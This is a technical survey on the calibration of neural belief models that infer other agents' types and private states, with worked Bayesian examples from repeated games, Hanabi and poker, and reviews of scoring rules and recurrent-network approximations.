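# Calibration of learned neural belief models over other agents' types

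## Beliefs about other agents: types, private states and Bayes' rule

A belief model of another agent takes what one agent has observed and returns a probability distribution over something it cannot observe, either how the other agent behaves or what the other agent can see. A self-driving car might have such a distribution over how aggressive the driver in the next lane is, and a card-playing program might have one over its opponent's hand. In small problems, Bayes' rule gives the distribution exactly. In larger ones, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who train neural networks by trial and error to collect reward, train a network to approximate it. The approximation may not be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the things it gives an 80% chance turn out true. Calibration is hardest when the network is applied to agents outside the set it learned from.

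### Policies, histories and types

An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. The situation is usually the whole *interaction history*, which is the sequence of states and actions so far. When agents observe different things, each has its own history of observations and actions.

A *type* is whatever determines how another agent maps its observations to actions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box programme that takes in the history and returns a probability for every available action. The programme can contain anything, so an agent that learns during the game, or retaliates from the third round onward, still has a single type, because one programme produces all of that behaviour. Types can also be continuous. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with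 Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013) describes the other agent by a set of continuous parameters. For example, a few hidden parameters can determine how a human driver behaves across many traffic situations.

The concept of a type comes from game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) analysed games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. Such a player must guess the other's payoffs, then guess what the other has guessed about his own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that chance draws each player from a population of different "types". In his example of two competing firms, a type comprises production costs, financial resources and a state of information. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's, and both know the probabilities that govern the draw. Work in AI usually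 drops the assumption that these probabilities are known. The agent knows neither the true types nor their frequencies, so a designer has to supply a guess at both.

### The update over types

Suppose the observer starts with a list of candidate types and a prior probability P(θ) for each type θ. Whenever the other agent acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the probability which that type gave to the action, and then rescales so that the total is one. After t actions the belief is

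b(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ) × π(a₀ | h₀, θ) × π(a₁ | h₁, θ) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁, θ)

where π(a | h, θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ takes action a after history h, and ∝ means "proportional to". The observer's own moves and the events of chance drop out of the product, because they are equally probable under every type.

An observer and another agent play a repeated game. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect, and both see every move. The observer considers two types for the other agent and gives each a prior of 0.5. A *reciprocator* cooperates in the first round with probability 0.9, and afterwards copies the observer's previous move with probability 0.9. An *opportunist* cooperates with probability 0.3 in every round, regardless of earlier moves. The observer cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2.

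| Round | Other agent's action | Probability if reciprocator | Probability if opportunist | Belief in reciprocator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | cooperates | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 3 | defects | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.92 |

The last line of the table is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 divided by the sum of that number and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7. The third action hardly changes the belief because both types were likely to defect then. If the observer had cooperated in round 2, the same defection would have been unlikely from a reciprocator, and the belief would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.56. The prior also matters, since an observer who began at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would end at 0.74 on the same evidence.

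Albrecht and colleagues prove that, with this update, the observer's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if the other agent keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and no type on the list starts at probability zero. But the observer can predict accurately without knowing the type. In one of their examples, two types cooperate for as long as the observer does. After the observer defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An observer who always cooperates never learns which type it faces. If it defects once and the other agent switches immediately, its belief in the 0.5 type moves to five in six and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

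The update also depends heavily on the type staying fixed. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the agent's type is chosen at random each round. Once both actions have appeared, each type has assigned probability zero to an observed action, so the belief is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, which works in this case but does worse in an easier one. If the agent always plays A and the only alternative type flips a coin between A and B, the probability of the correct type settles at two thirds with addition but converges to one with multiplication.

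### Hanabi

Everything in the repeated game was visible. Much of the research on learned beliefs instead uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden cards, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark for AI. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's hand but never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

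On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. This spends one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card of its colour, it joins the stack, and completing a stack recovers a token. If it is not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

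The game ends when the players complete all five stacks, the team loses its third life, or the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, although Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research let such teams keep their points.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore infer more from an action than its literal content by asking why the partner chose it.

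### The other agent's type and its private state

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of such reading. A partner points at a card and says it is green. That the card is green is grounded information, because it is certainly true whoever gave the hint. If the two players have also agreed to name the colour only of playable cards, then the card is playable too. This second conclusion depends entirely on the partner's convention, that is, on its type.

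So there are two different objects of belief. One is the type. The other is the *private state*: facts that only some of the players can see. In poker that means the opponent's cards. In Hanabi it includes the observer's own hand, which the partner sees and the observer does not. For a private state x the update looks much as before,

b(x | hₜ, θ) ∝ P(x) × the product of π(a | h, x, θ) over the observed actions

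but θ now stands on the side of what the observer takes as given. Without a type there are no action probabilities to multiply. Hu and colleagues make the point formally: the distribution over hidden states after a given history is undefined until someone specifies which policy produced that history. An observer can decline to interpret actions at all and keep only the grounded information, which is safe but throws evidence away. To get more out of an action it must know the type, assume one, or average over a belief about types.

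A small poker game from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) shows how much inferences about an opponent's private state can depend on its type. The opponent draws a King or a Jack with equal probability and bets either $10 or $1, while the observer always holds a Queen. Suppose we add two opponent types to this game. A straightforward opponent bets $10 on 90% of Kings and 10% of Jacks, and a deceptive one does the reverse. After a $10 bet, the probability of a King is 0.9 if the opponent is straightforward and 0.1 if it is deceptive. An observer who considers the types equally likely still assigns a King probability 0.5, the same as before the bet. Both types bet $10 in half of all hands, so playing more hands doesn't change the observer's belief about the type if the opponent never shows its cards, as the paper assumes.

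An error about another agent's type therefore carries over into the belief about its private state. Even if the calculation is correct, the resulting belief can be confident and wrong because it was computed for a different type of partner. Many methods for Hanabi run this risk by design. For example, *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) assumes that all players know every player's policy.

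Harsanyi treated an unknown type as one more chance event, like a card dealt from a deck, so Bayes' rule applies to both. The practical difference is where the prior comes from. The rules of a card game specify the deck's composition, but an observer is not given the true distribution of strangers' types. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) therefore presents a poker model that separates uncertainty about the game from uncertainty about the opponent's strategy.

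### Acting well under uncertainty about others

A belief is of use only if the agent acts on it. The ideal is known as interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning: given a prior over the other agents' policies, find the policy that collects the most reward on average, counting the reward lost while still learning whom one is dealing with. The trick is to make the belief part of the state. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, call the pair of environment state s and belief b a hyper-state. With two agents, in Hoang and Low's formulation, its value satisfies

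V(s, b) = max over u of Σᵥ P(v | s, b) × [ r(s, u, v) + φ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, u, v) V(s′, bᵥ) ]

Here u is the agent's own action and v the other agent's. P(v | s, b) is the probability of v averaged over the belief, r is the immediate reward, φ is a discount factor below one, and bᵥ is the belief after seeing v. Because the value of the next step depends on bᵥ, the equation already accounts for the value of information, so no separate rule for exploration is necessary. Defecting against the two irritable types above would be informative but might permanently end cooperation, so the optimal policy defects only if the information is worth the expected loss.

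The equation is hard to solve. Hoang and Low's exact method represents the value by a set of functions for each state, and the size of the set grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With only two states and two actions per player, starting from one function per state, their recursion yields 2 functions after one step, 32 after two and 2,097,152 after three. The problem is harder still if the other agent also holds beliefs about the observer. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that such models involve an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, which becomes computable only after drastic truncation.

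The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes a 2007 design in which one network estimates a mixture of types from the observed actions and another chooses actions given that estimate. Zintgraf and colleagues also divide the work this way, and train both parts on games against agents sampled from the prior. The belief network therefore learns to approximate the posterior for that prior, which in practice is whatever population of agents the researchers could assemble. Training does not guarantee that the network's estimates will match the frequencies in any other population.

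### Self-play, cross-play and unfamiliar agents

The easiest population to obtain is the agent itself. In *self-play*, researchers score agents with the same partners they trained with. In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents from separate training runs, which may differ only in the random seed. With two players, each agent takes each role once, and the cross-play score is the average of the two results.

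A game from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, shows why self-play and cross-play scores differ. Two players each pick one of ten identical levers, and they earn a point if they pick the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Agents from different runs settle on different levers, so a random pair of them can expect about 0.1. The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong method at the time, varying the seed and the network architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

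Cross-play between seeds is still a mild test, since all the agents are trained the same way. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked whether it misses failures that would appear if different teams had written the code. Using Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, in the card game Yokai, it found almost no difference, with average scores of 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations. That is reassuring, but it covers one method in one game. It leaves open what happens with partners from a different method, or with people, a setting that *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls ad-hoc teamplay. Such partners can differ in ordinary ways. For example, one of the test partners in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) almost always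 hints the rank of a playable card, which would puzzle a player used to colour hints.

For a belief network, agents or histories are *out of distribution* if they never or very rarely occurred in training. Suppose a network is trained on the games of eleven of those twelve Hanabi agents and then used with the twelfth. The partner is new, but its first colour hint may look familiar, since training may have contained thousands of identical hints that meant something else. In that case, nothing in the network's input shows that the partner is new. The history itself becomes out of distribution only later, when the partner does things that none of the eleven would have done.

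## What calibration means for a belief about another agent

In small problems the exact Bayesian update is calibrated, as the repeated game above shows. Suppose the observer plays 1,000 opponents, half of them reciprocators and half opportunists. In the first round about 450 reciprocators and 150 opportunists cooperate. Bayes' rule gives each of these 600 opponents a 75% chance of being a reciprocator, and 450 out of 600 is 75%. Of the 400 opponents that defect, 50 are reciprocators, which matches the 12.5% chance that Bayes' rule gives each of them. A neural network that only approximates this update may not be calibrated, so it needs testing.

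### Calibration and sharpness

Write b(h) for the belief after history h, a list of probabilities with one entry per type. The belief model is calibrated if, for every list q that it produces and every type k,

P(θ = k | b(h) = q) = qₖ

A belief model is calibrated if, among all the histories after which it returns the same list of probabilities q, each type k is the true one in a fraction qₖ of them. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) defines calibration this way for forecasts with any finite number of outcomes, and calls it "reliability". Much of machine learning uses a weaker condition. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) requires only that the confidence in the most probable answer match how often that answer is correct. A model that assigns three types probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 when their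 true frequencies are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 meets only the weaker condition. This matters to an agent if the third type is the dangerous one, because the model gives that type a third of its true probability.

The probability in the definition depends on the population. If only 200 of the 1,000 opponents were reciprocators, 180 of them and 240 opportunists would cooperate in round 1. After seeing cooperation, an observer that had kept its prior of 0.5 would still put the chance of a reciprocator at 75%, but the true share would be 43%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. *Sharpness*, the concentration of the forecasts, is a property of the forecasts alone. It can be measured without knowing any true types, for instance by the average entropy −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, which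 is low when the beliefs are sharp.

Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. A model that does not use the history and always returns the true frequencies of the types is perfectly calibrated, because its single prediction is correct on average. However, it gives the agent no information specific to the opponent it has met. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

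Even an exact posterior is calibrated only on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is not, in general, calibrated for any single value of the unknown. In the example, the posterior gives all 150 cooperating opportunists a 75% chance of being reciprocators. So if a researcher sorts test games by true type and finds that the beliefs about one type are usually wrong, that doesn't yet show a fault in the model.

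### Scoring a belief when the type is known

If the designers know the true type in each test game, they can score the belief directly. *Log loss* is −ln of the probability the belief gave the true type, averaged over cases. The *Brier score* sums the squared differences between each type's stated probability and its true value (1 for the true type, 0 for the others). Both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution.

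Two other tools measure calibration alone. A *reliability diagram* sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose there are three equally common types, and in each prediction a model gives a probability of 0.95 to one type and 0.025 to each of the others. The type given 0.95 is correct 80% of the time, and each of the other two is correct 10% of the time.

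| Belief | Top type correct | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 80% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 each (the prior) | 33% | 0 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

The first log loss is 0.8 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.025), or 0.04 + 0.74, so almost all of it comes from the one case in five where the model is wrong. Lowering the top probability to 0.80 reduces the loss by 0.14 without changing any guess. The prior has a perfect ECE but the worst log loss, so ECE should never be reported alone. Overconfidence can also cancel the value of a good guess, because a belief with 0.95 on its most likely type would have a higher log loss than the prior if that type were correct less than about 71% of the time.

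Bröcker proves that the expected value of any strictly proper score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. For the overconfident model, this is 1.10 − 0.46 + 0.14 = 0.78. Uncertainty is the loss of the prior, resolution is the reduction in loss from the model's distinctions between histories, and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution is also called sharpness. Unlike sharpness in Gneiting's sense, resolution depends on the outcomes.

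Raw log loss is also hard to compare across opponents. *InfoChess* (2026), which studies a game where agents infer the position of a hidden king, splits the loss of a belief into the entropy of the true distribution and the divergence of the belief from it. An opponent that moves its king unpredictably raises the entropy, so even a perfect belief has a higher loss against it than against a predictable one.

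Training on log loss should in principle produce a calibrated network, since the true conditional distribution minimises that loss. But Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one network, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse. A belief network that learns to recognise every partner in a small training pool could plausibly become overconfident in the same way.

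### Calibration in the course of a game

Unlike an image classifier, which makes one prediction per image, a belief model produces a new belief after every move, and the agent acts on each of them. Suppose a model gives its top type 0.7 throughout the game, and is right 50% of the time in early turns and 90% of the time in late ones. If there are as many early turns as late ones, the pooled reliability diagram looks perfect, even though the agent is overconfident when it chooses its opening moves. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too spread out. The pooled forecasts pass a standard check almost perfectly, although every forecast is biased. It is safer to compute calibration separately for each turn, or for each number of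 observed actions.

Errors within a game are also correlated. A network that is wrong about an opponent on turn 5 will probably still be wrong on turn 6, so twenty turns against one opponent are much weaker evidence than one turn against each of twenty opponents. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of poker players' actions and allows for this correlation by resampling complete hands instead of single decisions. If the 54,556 decision points in its evaluation data were independent, they would fix the accuracy to within about half a percentage point. On players absent from the calibration data, the accuracy was 52%, with an interval from 46% to 58%. The number of different players and hands limits the precision.

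The agent's own actions also affect which evidence it sees. This is not a problem for the exact posterior. Hu, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *ICMAPE*, prove for agents that jointly explore an unknown environment that the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis does not depend on the policy that collected them. The same holds for types, since the observer's own moves drop out of Bayes' rule. A learned network lacks this guarantee. If it trained only on games in which the observer always cooperated, it has never seen a response to defection, so training has not constrained its output for such histories. Changing the policy changes which histories the network sees but not the correct posterior for each one, which is known as *covariate shift*. A network can therefore be calibrated under the policy that produced its training data and miscalibrated under a better one. ICMAPE reduces the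 problem by training the inference network and the policies together, so that the network keeps learning from the true answers for histories the current policies generate.

An agent's choices also determine when its belief matters. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. On every turn, the model chose a move and separately gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it considered at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one was. Its Brier score at the moment of capture was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces.

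This experiment tests a language model's stated probabilities about a private state, rather than those of a trained belief network. The comparison with the uniform guess is somewhat harsh, as Joshi acknowledges, because players tend to leave unimportant pieces exposed, so a piece that can be captured is less likely than average to be royal. An exact posterior would already account for this. A belief that is correct for each history stays correct on any subset of histories that the agent picks using the history alone, but a belief that is correct only on average can be badly wrong on the subset where the agent acts.

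### Testing a type that has no label

So far, the other agent has had a true type against which a belief could be scored. Many of the networks in later sections instead learn their own representation of the other agent, a vector whose coordinates have no assigned meaning. A probability distribution over such vectors cannot be right or wrong about whether the agent is a reciprocator until someone connects the vectors to behaviour. Researchers have several indirect tests, each of which misses some errors.

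The most common test is to score the actions that the model predicts. It needs no labels, because each forecast can be checked against the other agent's next move. On the poker data, Hu and colleagues reduced the ECE of predicted actions from 0.071 to 0.044 relative to a baseline that only counts past actions. That baseline has no variable for the opponent's type, so a model can forecast actions fairly well without any belief about types. The test also can't distinguish types that behave alike in the histories it covers, such as the two irritable types described earlier if the observer never defects.

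Another option is to fit a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts a known type from the learned vector. Researchers have done this for beliefs about cards in the game Yokai. Because the probe outputs named types, all the scores above can be used. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the vector. The agent's policy may not use that information, and the probabilities come from the probe, whose training on labelled data can calibrate them. A probe also does not cover types missing from its training data.

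*Simulation-based calibration* tests the inference step. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in its current form. Suppose a type is a driver's aggressiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws a value from the prior, say 0.7, simulates a drive by such a driver, and gives the history to the belief model. The tester then takes 99 samples from the resulting belief and counts how many lie below 0.7. Over many repetitions, if the beliefs are correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If the beliefs are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, and counts near 0 and 99 become too frequent. For a learned vector without labels, the model's own action predictor can serve as the simulator if it can generate whole histories. The test then shows whether the encoder's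 beliefs are consistent with that predictor.

The usual form of this test cannot detect a belief that always equals the prior, because the true type and the samples then come from the same distribution and the rank counts are uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by ranking the samples on a quantity that also depends on the data. A good choice is the likelihood, the probability that each sampled type would have produced the observed history. The true type tends to explain its own history better than a type drawn from the prior, so if the belief is just the prior, the true type ranks too high too often. The paper also extends the method to discrete types by breaking ties at random. Neither change helps with real opponents who differ from the simulated ones, since every history in the test comes from the simulator.

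An easier check for beliefs about private states is to sample some states from the belief and see whether they are possible. A Hanabi deck contains only one green 5, so a sampled hand with two green 5s is wrong, as is one with a red card in a position that the partner has called green. This check catches beliefs that break the rules of the game, but not a belief that spreads its probability evenly over all possible hands or one that puts all its probability on the wrong possible hand. It also doesn't apply to types, because there is usually no rule that makes a type impossible.

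### Good predictions from the wrong types

Calibrated action predictions can come from a false belief about types, even when the types have names. Suppose every opponent in the repeated game cooperates with probability 0.6 in each round, whatever has happened before. A model that includes only reciprocators and opportunists, and considers them equally likely, predicts cooperation in round 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is exactly right even though neither type exists. The error appears in round 2. If both players cooperated in round 1, the model's belief in the reciprocator and its forecast of cooperation both rise to 0.75, while the true probability of cooperation is still 0.6.

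The same ambiguity arises when a model predicts people's answers to questions. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine viewers of a Van Gogh painting, half of whom report contentment and half sadness. In one population, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A 50/50 forecast is calibrated for both populations. Learning how a viewer reads the painting would settle the answer in the first population, but the second has no such difference in readings to learn. Li and colleagues show that, compared with a forecast conditioned on each person's reading, a single pooled forecast has an average log score that is worse by the mutual information between reading and choice. This loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) in the first population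 if each viewer is certain of their answer, and zero in the second.

Their training method, *belief-grouped policy optimization*, makes a model report the groups separately. The "beliefs" in its name are those of the people who answer, so they serve as the types. Given a question, the model lists up to four beliefs, estimates the share of people who hold each, and predicts how those people would choose. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each belief produced an observed choice, as in the update over types after a single action. The log score for that choice counts towards each belief's predictions in proportion to this probability.

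Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known types. Each simulated rater followed one rule, picking either the large, the metal, the red or the leftmost object in a scene. Each rater also had a label that matched the rule 70% of the time. The full method assigned choices to rules almost perfectly. Another version skipped Bayes' rule and credited each choice to rules using only the rater's label. Its error in predicting the pooled choices was 0.040, compared with 0.034 for the full method, where zero is a perfect match. But taking a rater's label into account no longer improved its forecasts, whereas the full method achieved 82.5% of the possible improvement. The two versions would therefore have looked nearly equal in a test on pooled predictions.

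Even this method does not fully identify the types. Li and colleagues show that when each person makes only one choice, many different lists of beliefs imply the same distribution of choices and labels, and all of them earn the same log score. They add a small penalty per belief to favour short lists, but a shorter list may not be the true one. Games provide more data because the observer sees the same agent move many times. These repeated observations exposed the false mixture in round 2 above. They help only if the test scores whole sequences of moves, and only for types that behave differently somewhere in those sequences.

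### Collapsed beliefs and justified confidence

A belief can fail in two opposite ways, both called collapse. In an *overconfident collapse*, the belief puts nearly all its probability on one type without enough evidence. In a *posterior collapse*, the encoder returns the prior regardless of the history. The second term comes from variational training, which fits an encoder together with a network that predicts behaviour from the encoder's output. If that network can predict behaviour directly from the history, the encoder's output may carry no information.

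ECE detects overconfident collapse but misses posterior collapse, since the prior is calibrated. Entropy is high and constant after a posterior collapse, but low entropy may mean either an overconfident collapse or a well-founded conclusion. In the repeated game, an observer that always cooperates and sees five cooperations in a row should assign probability 0.996 to the reciprocator, because each cooperation triples the odds. A network that returns 0.996 after those five rounds is correct, but one that returns it after a single cooperation has collapsed, since the evidence supports only 0.75. The two outputs are identical, so distinguishing them requires a comparison with the exact posterior, or with the true types over many games.

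A belief that stays at the prior may also be correct, as it is for the two poker opponents described earlier. Diagnosing posterior collapse therefore requires giving the encoder histories that distinguish between types, such as a long run of cooperation and a long run of defection against a cooperative observer, and checking whether its output changes.

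## Recurrent networks that infer the type from the history

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. This suits beliefs about other agents, because the history also grows by one step at a time. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as two functions:

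sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) and yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The input xₜ contains the agent's latest observation, its own last action and any reward. The function g updates the hidden state s, and f computes the output y. An exact Bayesian observer has the same structure. In the repeated game with reciprocators and opportunists, its hidden state could be the current odds between the two types and the observer's last move, and g would apply Bayes' rule. A neural network has to learn a similar summary in training.

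### Type classifiers, RL² and DRON

The final layer of a *type classifier* computes a score zₖ for each type and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Designers train the classifier on games where they know the other agent's type. A policy then uses the probabilities to choose actions.

The alternative is to leave out the types and feed the hidden state directly into the policy. RL² (Duan et al., 2016), which Zintgraf et al. later compared with their variational encoder, trains a recurrent policy this way on reward alone. The network keeps its hidden state over several episodes of the same task, so it can use what it learned in earlier episodes in later ones. If the task is to play with a partner drawn from a population, the hidden state has to carry some information about the partner's type. However, RL² never outputs a probability for a type,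 so measuring its calibration requires fitting a probe to the hidden state.

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) tested a design called DRON in a simple soccer game against an opponent that chose an offensive or a defensive mode for each game. In this test, DRON receives hand-made summaries of the history, such as how often the opponent has approached the agent, and has no recurrent network. In one version, several "expert" networks estimate the value of each action, and a softmax layer weights the experts according to the opponent's behaviour. Its reward averaged 0.675 late in training, compared with 0.616 for a network that treated the opponent as part of the environment.

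The weights on the experts look like a belief about the opponent's mode, but He and colleagues trained them only to produce good value estimates. Two, three or four experts worked about equally well, although the opponent had only two modes. So a weight of 0.8 on one expert can't be read as an 80% probability that the opponent is in a particular mode.

### Why log loss leads to the posterior

As mentioned earlier, log loss is lowest for the true conditional distribution. For a type classifier, the proof is short. Let b(θ | h) be the exact posterior when partners come from the training mix, and q(θ | h) the network's output. For a given history h, the expected log loss is

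−Σ b(θ | h) ln q(θ | h) = −Σ b(θ | h) ln b(θ | h) + Σ b(θ | h) ln [ b(θ | h) / q(θ | h) ]

where the sums run over types. Averaging over the histories that occur in training gives

expected log loss = H(θ | h) + E[ KL(b ‖ q) ]

The expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the conditional entropy of the type given the history, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect observer, so the network can't change it. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the posterior, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network returns the exact posterior, which is calibrated on the training mix.

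*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the corresponding proof for networks that predict the next observation. The loss is lowest when the network averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A network trained to predict a partner's actions should therefore behave as if it had a belief about types, even though it never outputs one.

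The argument describes the minimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) name two conditions: some setting of the network's weights must produce the Bayesian answer, and training must find that setting. They also prove that a model without memory generally fails the first condition, however large it is. No known theorem guarantees the second, according to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), although networks often come close in practice.

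Limited data causes a separate problem. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that on a finite set of sequences, the log loss is lowest for a network that reproduces the frequencies in that set. Long histories rarely repeat, so in a finite set of games almost every long history appears with only one type, and that type's frequency given the history is 100%. A network that memorises the games can therefore become overconfident, like the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested.

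### Comparisons with exact Bayesian agents

With enough simulated data, the approximation can be very good. Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks that they could solve exactly. In ten, a network predicts the next item in a random sequence, such as the flips of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs and trains on reward, as in RL². Over episodes of 20 steps, the trained recurrent networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian agents in their predictions and rewards.

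The hidden states matched the Bayesian summaries less closely. An exact observer needs only the number of heads and tails, so it ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The networks could end up in different states after these two sequences, apparently because they kept some record of the order.

Genewein and colleagues used a harder problem, in which the probability of a 1 in a binary sequence changes at unannounced moments, much as a partner might change its habits during a game. Several kinds of network came close to the exact solution on sequences of 256 digits, their training length. Their performance declined on sequences of up to 4,096 digits but stayed reasonable.

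Agarwal and colleagues found that LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design, handled unknowns that stay fixed but failed on hidden states that change over time, where transformers succeeded. Genewein and colleagues' LSTMs did cope with change, but they always faced the same statistical pattern of changes, whereas Agarwal and colleagues gave every sequence its own transition probabilities. An agent's type is easier for an LSTM to infer when it stays fixed throughout a game.

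None of these studies measures the calibration of probabilities for named hypotheses. Hu and colleagues measured it for ICMAPE, a method for agents that jointly explore an unknown environment. Over 10,000 test runs of one task, the expected calibration error was 0.0065, and predicted probabilities were within 0.02 of the actual frequencies in every confidence bin. About half of the predicted probabilities were below 0.1, which keeps the average error low, but the top bin was also well calibrated, with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. The result pools all time steps, so early and late errors could cancel out. It also concerns an environment rather than another agent, and the test runs came from the same distribution as the training runs.

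### A prior built into the weights

A classifier's prior is its training mix. The designer never enters this prior explicitly, and it exists only in the weights.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, show what happens when the population changes. Their network observes agents in a grid world, each of which chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities of its own. In one population, almost every agent has a single favourite action. In another, the agents spread their choices more evenly. (The network processes past episodes separately and adds up the results, so it isn't recurrent across episodes, but the log-loss argument is the same.)

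After seeing one action, an exact observer of the first population expects the agent to repeat it with probability 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the second. An observer trained on the first population would therefore be badly overconfident about the second. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their network on one population and tested it on another, its errors closely followed those of an exact Bayesian observer with the wrong prior. Genewein and colleagues saw much the same when they altered how often their sequences changed, so a network that infers well can still make these errors. However, when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one network on both kinds of population, it learned to infer from an agent's behaviour which kind the agent came from.

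If only the frequencies of the types have changed, and the designer knows the new ones, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction. The network's output is proportional to the training prior P(θ) times the likelihood of the history. Dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one, P′(θ), gives

b′(θ | h) ∝ q(θ | h) × P′(θ) / P(θ)

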